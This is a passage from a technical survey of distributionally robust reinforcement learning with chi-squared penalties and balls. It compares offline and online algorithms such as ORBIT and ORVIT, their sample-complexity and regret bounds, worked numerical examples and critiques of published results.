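where the expectation is under μ_i. The learner has only d unknown numbers to estimate at each step, whatever the number of states.

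If no cap is active, the d-rectangular adversary lowers the value at (s,a) by Σ φ_i·Var_i[V]/(4λ), where Var_i is the variance under factor i. An adversary that can change each state-action pair freely would lower it by the full variance divided by 4λ. The full variance also includes the spread between the factors' means, so the d-rectangular adversary never lowers the value by more.

The protection can be much weaker when the adversary can change only the factors. Suppose an action puts equal weight on two factors, one that always leads to a state worth 10 and one that always leads to a state worth 0. The adversary can't change a deterministic factor, so the action keeps its nominal value of 5. If each factor instead leads to either state with equal probability, the nominal value is still 5, but the penalised value at λ = 3 is about 2.92. The choice of features therefore determines which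 changes the policy is protected against. With one feature per state-action pair, d equals SA and the model is the ordinary rectangular one.

This example also shows that robust learning requires more of the data than ordinary offline learning does. If every logged pair has features (½, ½), the two cases produce identical logs, an even split between 10 and 0, so no amount of such data can show whether the penalised value is 5 or 2.92. An ordinary learner needs only the average, which it can estimate accurately from these logs.

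### Pessimistic value iteration with a chi-squared penalty

The algorithm, robust regularised pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it does the following:

1. Add up the matrices φφᵀ over the K logged pairs, and add the identity matrix. Call the result Λ.
2. For a clipping level α, fit the capped next-state values min(V(s′), α) as a linear function of the features, using ridge regression (least squares with a small pull towards zero). The d coefficients estimate the mean of the capped values under each factor.
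3. Fit the squares of the capped values in the same way, which gives an estimate of their second moment under each factor.
4. For each factor, take ŵ_i as the maximum over α of mean − (second moment − mean²)/(4λ).
5. Compute Q(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a)·(θ_i + ŵ_i) − Γ(s,a), and clip it to the range that returns from this step onwards can take.
6. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q(s,a).

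The fourth step uses the capped dual of the chi-squared penalty, with regression estimates in place of exact moments. The objective is piecewise quadratic in α, with breaks at the logged next-state values. Without clipping, a program can therefore find the exact maximum by checking each piece.

Suppose each state-action pair has its own feature and the log contains 100 trials of the 10-or-0 action, 90 of which led to the good state. The regressions divide by 101 instead of 100, so they give a mean of 8.91 and a second moment of 89.1. At λ = 3, ŵ is 8.10, slightly below the exact 8.25. When features overlap, the two regressions can be so inconsistent that the estimated variance is negative, so the adversary appears to help the agent. The bonus has to be large enough to cover such errors.

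The bonus is

Γ(s,a) = β · Σ φ_i(s,a) · u_i,

where u_i is the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of Λ⁻¹. With one feature per pair, u_i is 1/√(n_i+1) for a pair with n_i logged visits. If all logged features are (½, ½), both u_i stay above 0.7 however large K is, so the algorithm recognises that it can't separate the factors.

### What the chi-squared bound contains

With high probability, the gap is at most 2β times the sum of Σ φ_i·u_i over the H steps, averaged along the best robust policy under the worst admissible model. For the chi-squared penalty, the theorem sets

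β = 8dH · (1 + 3H/(4λ)) · √ξ,

where ξ is a logarithm of K, H, d, 1/λ and the allowed failure probability.

The factor H(1 + 3H/(4λ)) comes from the three estimated terms in the fourth step of the algorithm. Values range up to H, so if the regression has a relative error e, the mean is off by up to eH, the square of the mean by up to 2eH², and the second moment by up to eH². Dividing the last two by 4λ and adding all three gives eH(1 + 3H/(4λ)). β has a factor of d because the algorithm uses the same log at every step, so the values it regresses depend on the data. The proof therefore needs the regression to be accurate for every value function the algorithm could produce. Each of these functions depends on d weights and a d × d matrix, which is about d² parameters, and the square root of that number gives the factor d.

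The rest depends on coverage. With one feature per pair, the coverage constant c† is the largest number for which the log contains every pair at least c† times as often as the best robust policy visits it, under any admissible model. For general features, the condition also requires the log to separate the factors. Each factor then contributes at most 1/√(c†K) per step, and adding up d factors and H steps gives a gap of order

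d²H²(1 + H/λ) / √(c†K).

Tang and colleagues present this as the first bound for the chi-squared divergence with d-rectangular models. Under the bound, reducing the gap to ε takes a number of trajectories proportional to d⁴H⁴(1 + H/λ)²/(c†ε²).

As a sample budget, this is far too pessimistic. Take d = 10, H = 20, λ = 3, a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of failure. With all constants and logarithms included and c† = 1, the theorem needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ trajectories. (This uses a leading constant of 16, the product of the 2 and the 8 above; the published corollary prints 8.)

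Because the algorithm is pessimistic, its estimated value for the starting state is, with high probability, a lower bound on the learned policy's penalised value. In principle this is more useful than a rate, since the user can read it off without knowing c†. With the theorem's β, however, this estimate is usually zero. In the same example, a factor needs nearly 30 million logged visits before its bonus falls below 20, the highest possible return. The experiments therefore used much smaller values, β = 1 on the simulated linear problem and β = 0.1 on the put option. For the option's 20 steps, the theorem's β under a total variation penalty is above 1,400 even with a single feature, so the guarantee doesn't cover the policies in those tests.

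### What a smaller penalty weight costs

Lowering λ raises the data requirement through both the factor (1 + 3H/(4λ))² and coverage. The log must cover what Tang and colleagues call the robustly admissible set, which contains every model whose factors have a divergence of at most max V/λ. This bound follows from the earlier argument that the adversary never accepts a penalty larger than its gain. The set is a by-product of the proof, not a constraint on the adversary, and it grows as λ falls.

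The table gives the results for H = 20 and one feature per pair, using H as the bound on max V. Suppose the best robust policy generated the log, and one state where that policy must act has nominal probability 0.01. The last column compares the required number of trajectories with the number required when λ is very large.

| λ | Factor from β | Admissible divergence, H/λ | Highest probability of the rare state | Trajectories, relative |
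| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 34 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2 | 0.15 | 94 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 0.21 | 334 |
| 2 | 72 | 10 | 0.32 | about 2,300 |

For the chi-squared penalty, the admissible set is often larger than necessary. The adversary's divergence is the variance of the capped values divided by 4λ². Values between 0 and H have a variance of at most H²/4, so the divergence is at most H²/(16λ²), which is smaller than the set's current limit of H/λ whenever λ exceeds H/16. At λ = 20, the limit falls from 1 to 1/16. The proof only has to cover the models that the adversary would pick, so this smaller set is enough. The rare state's probability could then reach only 0.035, and the relative requirement in that row would fall from 34 to about 11.

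With a total variation penalty, the bound on the gap has no factor in λ, while with a Kullback–Leibler penalty it contains e^(H/λ). At H = 20 and λ = 3, the Kullback–Leibler bound is about 40 times the chi-squared one, ignoring logarithms. This comparison uses the same λ for both penalties, which doesn't make their adversaries equally strong.

### The part of the bound that no algorithm can avoid

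Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For each of the three divergences, there are problems and a log for which no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times

max over P of Σ E[ Σ φ_i(s_h,a_h) · u_i ].

This is the same coverage sum as in the upper bound, and it depends on the best robust policy and the admissible set in the same way. A dataset that misses the states this policy visits under the adversary's models therefore limits every method. The result holds once the number of trajectories K exceeds the order of both d⁶ and d³H²/λ². For d = 10, d⁶ is one million.

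The two bounds differ by a factor of β. Leaving out constants and logarithms, β is dH(1 + 3H/(4λ)), or 1,200 in the example with d = 10, H = 20 and λ = 3. Since the suboptimality gap shrinks like 1/√K, reaching a given gap takes about 1.4 million times as many trajectories under the upper bound as under the lower one.

Part of this factor is probably an artifact of the proof. For total variation balls, Tang and colleagues cite two 2024 algorithms whose bounds have d and d^(3/2) in place of d², although the first needs a dataset that covers everything. Tang and colleagues write that the same techniques would tighten their analysis. The factor in λ is harder to judge. In the simulator example with two permanent states, the number of draws had to grow at least like 1/λ because increasingly rare events dominated the value. Such events are scarce in a fixed dataset but common under the adversary,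 so the coverage sum also grows and may account for the whole increase.

### Fitted Q-iteration with general function classes

Assuming linear features with exactly the right mixture structure is a strong assumption. Panaganti and colleagues instead use two classes of functions, such as neural networks. F contains candidate Q-functions, and G contains candidate functions g(s,a) that give the dual variable η for each state and action. The setting is discounted, each state-action pair has its own penalty, and the dataset consists of N independent transitions.

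The algorithm extends fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a new Q-function to targets computed from the previous one. For the chi-squared penalty, each round has two steps, where V(s′) is the largest current Q-value at the logged next state:

1. Choose the g in G with the lowest average of (g(s,a) − V(s′))₊²/(4λ) − g(s,a) over the log.
2. Choose the Q in F that best fits, in least squares, the targets r + γ·( g(s,a) − λ − (g(s,a) − V(s′))₊²/(4λ) ).

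Under rectangularity, the best η at one state-action pair doesn't restrict the best η at another, so one minimisation over functions can replace a separate search at every pair. Each target needs only a single next state, which suits a dataset where no state occurs twice.

There is no bonus in this algorithm, so errors anywhere can attract the learned policy, and the coverage condition is much stronger. The log must cover the pairs that any policy could reach, under any model with divergence up to 1/(λ(1−γ)). If √C is the largest ratio between the frequency of a pair under such a policy and model and its frequency in the log, the required number of transitions grows like

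C · log(|F||G|) · ( 1/(λ(1−γ)²) + 1/(1−γ) + λ )² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²).

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the terms other than C and the logarithm come to about 10¹³ at λ = 100 and 10¹⁶ at λ = 1. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^(32,000,000) functions, so the logarithm contributes another factor of about 22 million.

More data doesn't remove the error caused by an imperfect function class. The bound multiplies the error in fitting the targets by about 2√(6C)/(1−γ)², which is roughly 49,000·√C at γ = 0.99. If the root mean square misfit is 0.01 and values go up to 100, the bound on the gap is at least 490, which is too large to be informative. The theorem shows which factors the method depends on, but it can't guarantee how well a particular network will perform.

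### Logs that cover every state and action

Shi and colleagues treat the constrained problem with a chi-squared ball and a finite table. They assume that every state-action pair appears in the log with probability at least μ_min > 0. Every estimate then becomes accurate eventually, so ordinary robust value iteration works without a bonus. To reach a gap of ε at every state, it is enough to have

(1+σ) / (μ_min(1−γ)⁴ε²)

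independent transitions, apart from constants and logarithms.

The result is the simulator bound with 1/μ_min in place of SA, and their lower bound changes in the same way. For the upper bound, the substitution has a simple justification. A learner can discard surplus transitions until every pair has the same number, which turns the log into simulator data. The same step carries the sharper 2026 simulator bound in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* over to logs, where it becomes

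1/(μ_min(1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1−γ)).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1, σ = 0.25 and 1,000 equally frequent state-action pairs, the required number of transitions falls from 125 billion to 51 billion. At σ = 0.01, it falls from about 100 billion to 11 billion. If one pair occurs once in a million transitions, these figures grow a thousandfold, even if no sensible policy would use that pair.

The table sets the three guarantees side by side.

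| | Tang and colleagues | Panaganti and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary | Pays to change d shared factors | Pays to change each pair | Has a ball at each pair |
| Model of the problem | Known linear features | General function classes | Finite table |
| What the log must cover | The best robust policy, under admissible models | Every policy, under models with divergence up to 1/(λ(1−γ)) | Every state-action pair |
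| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of covering a needed pair 100 times less often | 100 times the data | 10,000 times the data | 100 times the data |

The last row follows from how each bound depends on its coverage constant. The gap is proportional to the ratio √C itself in Panaganti and colleagues' bound, and to the square root of such a ratio in the other two.

Partial coverage is the weakest of the three conditions, but a user can't check it. The user can see the frequencies in the log, but not the best robust policy or the states it would reach under the adversary's models, which the learner is trying to find. *ORVIT* (2025), a paper on learning through live interaction, objects to importing coverage assumptions from offline theory because nobody has the prior knowledge to justify them.

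### The gap is not a loss of return in the real environment

All of these bounds measure the gap in the robust objective. A small gap means that the learned policy is nearly optimal against the chosen adversary, but its return may still be far from optimal in the environment where it is deployed.

In the earlier choice between the risky 10-or-0 action and a safe 8, the best penalised policy at λ = 2 takes the safe action, so its gap is zero. If the environment is the nominal one, that policy earns 1 less on average than the risky action would. More logged data doesn't reduce this loss, because it comes from λ, not estimation. For the same reason, gaps at different values of λ aren't comparable, and a policy with a smaller gap at a larger λ may be worse.

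Together with the earlier guarantee, the penalised gap gives a lower bound on the learned policy's return in every model. If the gap is at most ε, the policy's return in an environment P is at least the best penalised value, minus ε, minus λ times the expected total divergence along its path. Of these terms, the logged data help reduce only ε.

With shared factors, the guarantee covers fewer environments. Suppose the earlier action, which gives equal weight to a factor that always leads to a state worth 10 and one that always leads to a state worth 0, in the real environment leads to the state worth 0 with probability 0.9. An ordinary chi-squared penalty at λ = 3 guarantees a value of at least 2.92 − 3 · 0.64 ≈ 1.0, and the true value is 1. Under d-rectangularity, the environment could produce this change only by moving a deterministic factor to a state it never reached in the original model.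 The divergence is then infinite, so the guarantee of 5 that the learner computed from the log doesn't apply.

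## What if the learner must explore the nominal environment itself?

Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, an online learner collects its own data one episode at a time, so it can fill gaps by seeking out the states it knows least about. But it can act only in the nominal environment, while its score depends on the worst model the adversary may choose.

Suppose the learner plays K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and uses policy π_k in episode k. The standard score is the regret,

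Regret(K) = Σ over k of ( V*(s₁) − V^{π_k}(s₁) ),

where s₁ is the starting state, V* is the best robust value and V^{π_k} is the robust value of π_k. Each term is a suboptimality gap, either for the ball or for the penalty.

Regret here measures lost robust value, not the reward lost during training. In the earlier choice between the 10-or-0 gamble and a safe 8, an agent that keeps gambling earns 9 per episode on average, more than the safe action gives, but at σ = 0.25 each episode still adds 0.5 to its regret. If the regret grows like √K, the average gap shrinks like 1/√K, so a policy drawn at random from the K that the learner used is close to optimal for large K.

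### A state that training almost never reaches

Suppose a robot looks after a machine that stamps 40 parts per episode. Each part leaves residue with probability 0.8. The first part that leaves none triggers a cleaning cycle, and the machine then runs safely until the episode ends. If all 40 parts leave residue, the machine jams, and the robot must choose among ten repair procedures, only one of which works.

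In the nominal environment, the machine jams in about one episode out of 7,500, so the robot needs roughly 75,000 episodes to try every procedure once. An ordinary learner loses almost nothing by ignoring jams. But an adversary with radius σ = 0.25 can make an event of probability 0.8 certain, so it makes every part leave residue, and the machine jams in every episode. The robust value then depends on the choice of procedure, which the robot has almost never had to make.

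He, Liu and colleagues call this the information deficit in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. Clever exploration doesn't help, because nothing the robot does makes a jam more likely. The chi-squared ball at least excludes states that the nominal model can never reach, which the robot could learn nothing about.

### Why fail-states help only with total variation

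Earlier work on online robust learning used total variation sets and assumed that the problem has fail-states, which give no reward and lead only to one another. A total variation adversary then never makes any other state more likely than it is in the nominal model, because moving the extra probability to a fail-state instead would lower the expected value without increasing the total variation distance. States that are rare in training therefore stay rare in the worst case. The learner needs no data about the fail-states, because every action there earns zero.

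Lu, Zhong, Zhang and Blanchet (2024) weakened the assumption to require only that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. According to *ORVIT*, with S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret for a total variation radius σ is of order √(min(H, 1/σ)·H²SAK). This is no worse than the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, √(H³SAK).

The argument fails for chi-squared because adding probability to a state increases the divergence by an amount that depends on the state's nominal probability. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.90, a rare state worth 4 with probability 0.01 and a fail-state with probability 0.09. The table shows what each adversary does.

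| Next state | Nominal | Total variation, radius 0.25 | Chi-squared, σ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth 10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Rare, worth 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| Fail-state | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The chi-squared adversary raises the probability of every next state that is worth less than average, so it nearly doubles the probability of the rare state. If the action can't lead to the fail-state in the nominal model, the adversary can't give that state any probability. If the other two states then have nominal probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it raises the rare one to 0.06.

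### The supremal visitation ratio

He and colleagues measure the deficit with the supremal visitation ratio C. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h in the nominal environment, and let q(s) be the same probability under the worst model for π. C is the largest value of q(s)/d(s) over all policies, steps and states. It equals 1 when there is no adversary and is about 7,500 in the machine example.

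A short calculation shows how C enters the regret. After k episodes, a learner who has followed similar policies has seen state s about k·d(s) times, which is at least k·q(s)/C. Its estimation error at s is therefore at most of order √(C/(k·q(s))). In the worst case this error has weight q(s), which gives √(C·q(s)/k). Summed over K episodes, the loss from this state is of order √(C·q(s)·K).

The ratio can overstate the difficulty because it gives rare and common states the same weight. With σ = 0.25, an event of nominal probability 0.0001 has a ratio of 51 but stays rare even in the worst case, so mistakes after it have little effect on the return.

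### How ORBIT explores

The algorithm of He and colleagues, ORBIT (Online Robust Bellman Iteration), repeats three steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the rewards and the nominal transition probabilities from the observed averages and frequencies.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each state and action, compute the worst case around the estimated model with the capped dual formula, then add the reward and a bonus. Cap the result at the number of steps that remain.
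3. Play one episode in the nominal environment, taking the action with the highest estimate in each state.

For the chi-squared ball, the main part of the bonus after n visits is

(2 + √σ) · HS · √(2ℓ/n),

where ℓ is a logarithm of S, A, H, K and the allowed failure probability. For the penalty with weight λ, the factor (2 + √σ)H becomes 2H + 3H²/(4λ).

This bonus closely resembles the one that Tang and colleagues subtract in the offline setting, but ORBIT adds it. An online learner can be optimistic because it will try an action whose value it overestimates, and the new data will correct the estimate. An offline learner collects no new data, so the overestimate would remain.

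As in the offline bound, the gap in one episode is, with high probability, at most twice the sum of the bonuses along a path, here the path that the learner's own policy would take in its worst model. But the bonuses shrink with visits in the nominal environment, so the proof converts between visits in the two models, which introduces C.

### Regret for the ball and for the penalty

Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

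| Problem | Regret after K episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Ball of radius σ | (1 + √σ) · ( √(C·S³AH⁴K) + C·S²AH² ) |
| Penalty with weight λ | (1 + H/λ) · ( √(C·S³AH⁴K) + C·S²AH² ) |

He and colleagues present these as the first bounds of their kind for online learning with chi-squared sets and penalties. The term with √K dominates once K exceeds about C·SA. For an average gap of ε under the ball, it is enough to play

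(1 + √σ)² · C·S³AH⁴ / ε²

episodes. The machine example has about 45 states, 10 actions and 42 steps, so at ε = 1 the formula gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ episodes, against the 75,000 or so that it takes to try each repair once.

Part of this excess seems avoidable. To bound the error in the estimated mean, the proof uses an inequality that already covers every possible value function, which adds a factor of √S to the error. It then applies a union bound over a grid of value functions, which adds another factor of √S. Dropping the union bound would remove one factor of S from the number of episodes.

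The penalised bound is larger by a factor of order H when σ and λ are both constant. The ball's dual contains the standard deviation of the next-state values, while the penalty's dual contains their variance. If values range up to H, a relative error e in the estimated probabilities changes the standard deviation by about eH but the variance by about eH².

That comparison holds λ fixed while the horizon grows, which makes the penalised adversary stronger. At the largest possible standard deviation, H/2, the λ that matches a radius σ is H/(4√σ). Substituting this into the penalised bound turns 1 + H/λ into 1 + 4√σ, which removes the extra factor of H. The ratio C also differs between the two problems, because the penalised adversary can multiply a next state's probability by at most 1 + H/(2λ) in one step.

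### The part that no algorithm can avoid

He and colleagues prove a lower bound with a problem of only two steps. The first step leads to a critical state with probability p and otherwise to a state with reward 1. In the critical state, the rewards are noisy and one action is better than the rest by a small margin Δ. The adversary raises the critical state's probability to some p̃, so each wrong choice adds about p̃Δ to the regret. The learner sees the critical state only about Kp times and can't detect a margin much smaller than √(A/(Kp)). Choosing Δ at that threshold makes the regret at least of order

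p̃ · √(AK/p) = √( p̃ · C · AK ), with C = p̃/p.

When p̃ is a constant such as one half, the regret must grow at least as fast as √(CK). ORBIT's upper bounds grow at the same rate, so its dependence on C and K is optimal. The lower bound does not determine the best possible dependence on S and H.

To show how large the regret can get, He and colleagues choose C = 2^(2A), which forces a regret of order 2^A·√K. A total variation ball of radius one half is enough to produce this. A chi-squared ball needs a radius σ that grows with the number of actions, because one step can't make p̃²/p larger than 1+σ. With ten actions, p is about one in two million and σ is about 524,000, far larger than a designer would choose.

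At ordinary radii the difficulty comes from the length of the task, as in the machine example. Suppose that reaching the critical state takes n steps, each of which succeeds with nominal probability 1/(1+σ), the smallest probability that the adversary can raise to 1. The learner then reaches that state once in (1+σ)ⁿ episodes on average in the nominal environment, and in every episode under the worst model. The same argument as before gives a regret of at least order √((1+σ)ⁿ·AK). The table shows the average number of episodes per visit.

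| σ | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 7,500 | 57 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

So for any fixed radius, some problems become exponentially hard as the horizon grows. The difficulty disappears if the learner can start an episode in any state, because the robot can then practise repairs on a jammed machine. The simulator bounds therefore contain no factor exponential in the horizon.

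### Tests of ORBIT

He et al. built a three-step problem in which they could adjust the deficit. The agent reaches a critical state with nominal probability b, where one of ten actions is better than the others. With a total variation radius of one third, C is 3 + 1/b. At b = 0.01, C is 103, and 1,000 training episodes reach the critical state about ten times. As C increased, the learned policy's worst-case reward fell further below the best possible value of 0.5. They didn't run this test with chi-squared divergence.

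Experiments on a second problem, with three steps, five states and five actions, do include chi-squared, using a ball of radius 1 and a penalty with λ = 0.1. The test environments move a fraction x of the first step's probability of reaching the best state to a worthless state. After 1,000 training episodes, all the robust policies did better than the ordinary one once x exceeded 0.6.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. The best ordinary policy starts with action 0 and earns 1.11 when x is 0. The best policy for the chi-squared ball starts with action 4 and earns 0.62, and the two earn the same at x ≈ 0.61. The changed transition for action 0 has divergence 3x², so it leaves the ball at x ≈ 0.58. In this family of test environments, the robust policy does better only once the change is slightly larger than those it was designed to withstand.

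On Frozen Lake, the agent had 25 steps and a 10% chance of slipping sideways, and trained for 1,000 episodes. The tests reversed its chosen move with a probability of up to 0.3. The robust policies did better than the ordinary one in most cases. But the nominal model never moves the agent backwards, so all the tests with reversed moves lie outside every chi-squared ball around it, as do the tests of Panaganti and Kalathil. Of the six versions of ORBIT, the one with the chi-squared ball had the updates that took the most computation.

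In their experiments, He and colleagues replaced the bonus from the theory with a tuned constant divided by √K. The constant was 0.01 for chi-squared on Frozen Lake. With 16 states, 25 steps and σ = 0.5, the theoretical bonus stays above 1, the highest possible return, until the agent has tried an action about 100 million times in the same state at the same step. As written, the replacement is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't direct the agent towards unfamiliar ones.

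### ORVIT's bound without a visitation ratio

The algorithm in *ORVIT*, whose name stands for Optimistic Robust Value Iteration, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every robust value. It acts on the upper one and uses both to set the bonus, which depends partly on the variance of the next-state values. The chi-squared theorem puts no condition on the nominal model beyond finitely many states and actions, and it covers every σ > 0. The regret is of order

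√( H⁴(1+σ)SAK ),

and a lower bound has the same form. ORBIT's bound is larger by a factor of about S√C.

The objection to coverage assumptions in *ORVIT* also applies to the visitation ratio C. However, ORBIT's chi-squared bonus doesn't contain C, so a user can run the algorithm without knowing it. The ratio affects only how many episodes the guarantee requires.

More seriously, a bound without any such ratio may be false. In terms of transitions, the rate is H⁵(1+σ)SA/ε², the same as the 2023 simulator bound after conversion to a finite horizon, so exploration would require no extra samples. Take the machine example with 80 parts, a residue probability of one half and σ = 1, and let the right repair earn a reward of 1 and the others nothing. For ε = 0.5, the rate comes to about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes. The machine jams once in 10²⁴ episodes, so the robot will almost certainly never have seen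 a jam. It has to guess among ten repairs, which makes its expected gap 0.9.

Logarithmic factors cannot account for a difference of that size. Unless the hidden constant is allowed to grow exponentially with H, the theorem needs a condition missing from its statement. The published bonus also casts doubt on the rate. One of its terms is proportional to √σ·H²S/√n, and the sum of that term over all visits exceeds the stated regret by a factor of order HS.

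The lower bound of √(H⁴SAK) can't hold at small radii. As σ goes to zero, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, for which Ghosh and colleagues quote an achievable regret of √(H³SAK). Their proof sketch also sets the critical state's nominal probability to one half, which makes its formula for the worst-case probability exceed 1 when σ is above 1. Setting the nominal probability to 1/(1+σ) would fix that step.

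The experiments compare ORVIT with ORBIT and the standard non-robust algorithm UCB-VI on the Gambler's Problem and a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake. They use σ = 0.05, horizons of 40 and 80 steps, and ten runs. ORVIT had the lowest regret over 2,000 episodes and needed the fewest episodes to reach a given accuracy. Its advantage over UCB-VI was larger at the longer horizon.

That is useful evidence for the algorithm, but it hardly tests the information deficit. Compounding over 80 steps can multiply the regret by at most about 7 at σ = 0.05 and about 7,500 at σ = 0.25. A comparison at several radii on a problem like the machine example would show whether ORVIT's regret is independent of C.

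### Linear features and several agents

Two recent papers extend online robust learning to problems that are too large for a table. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the shared-factor model from the offline section. Its algorithm also penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy, such as an existing safe controller. The best policy then multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the Q-values, so the agent never has to search for the single best action, which is hard when actions are continuous. With d features, the average gap is of order d²H²/√K. The paper uses total variation for both its ball and its penalty on the transitions, so it has no chi-squared result.

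Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, do cover chi-squared. They study games in which several agents learn together, each with its own ball around the nominal model, and aim for an equilibrium in which no agent can raise its robust value by deviating alone. Their algorithm, RoMEX, learns the dual variables as functions, in the same spirit as the offline fitted Q-iteration. For chi-squared, the number of samples grows like the larger of

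H²D²/ε² and H⁷(1+√σ)⁴ · log(size of the function classes) / ε².

The coefficient D measures how well small errors on nominal data guarantee accurate worst-case values, so it plays a role similar to C's. In the machine example, D would have to be exponentially large. For finite tables, the paper replaces D with the number of states times the number of joint actions. The machine example contradicts that version too, because a game in which the other agents' actions change nothing is an ordinary single-agent problem.

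RoMEX is also impractical in its general form because it evaluates every deterministic joint policy in each episode. Even one agent with 16 states, 4 actions and 25 steps has more than 10²⁴⁰ such policies. Ghosh and colleagues used total variation in their experiments, so the chi-squared result has not yet been tested empirically.
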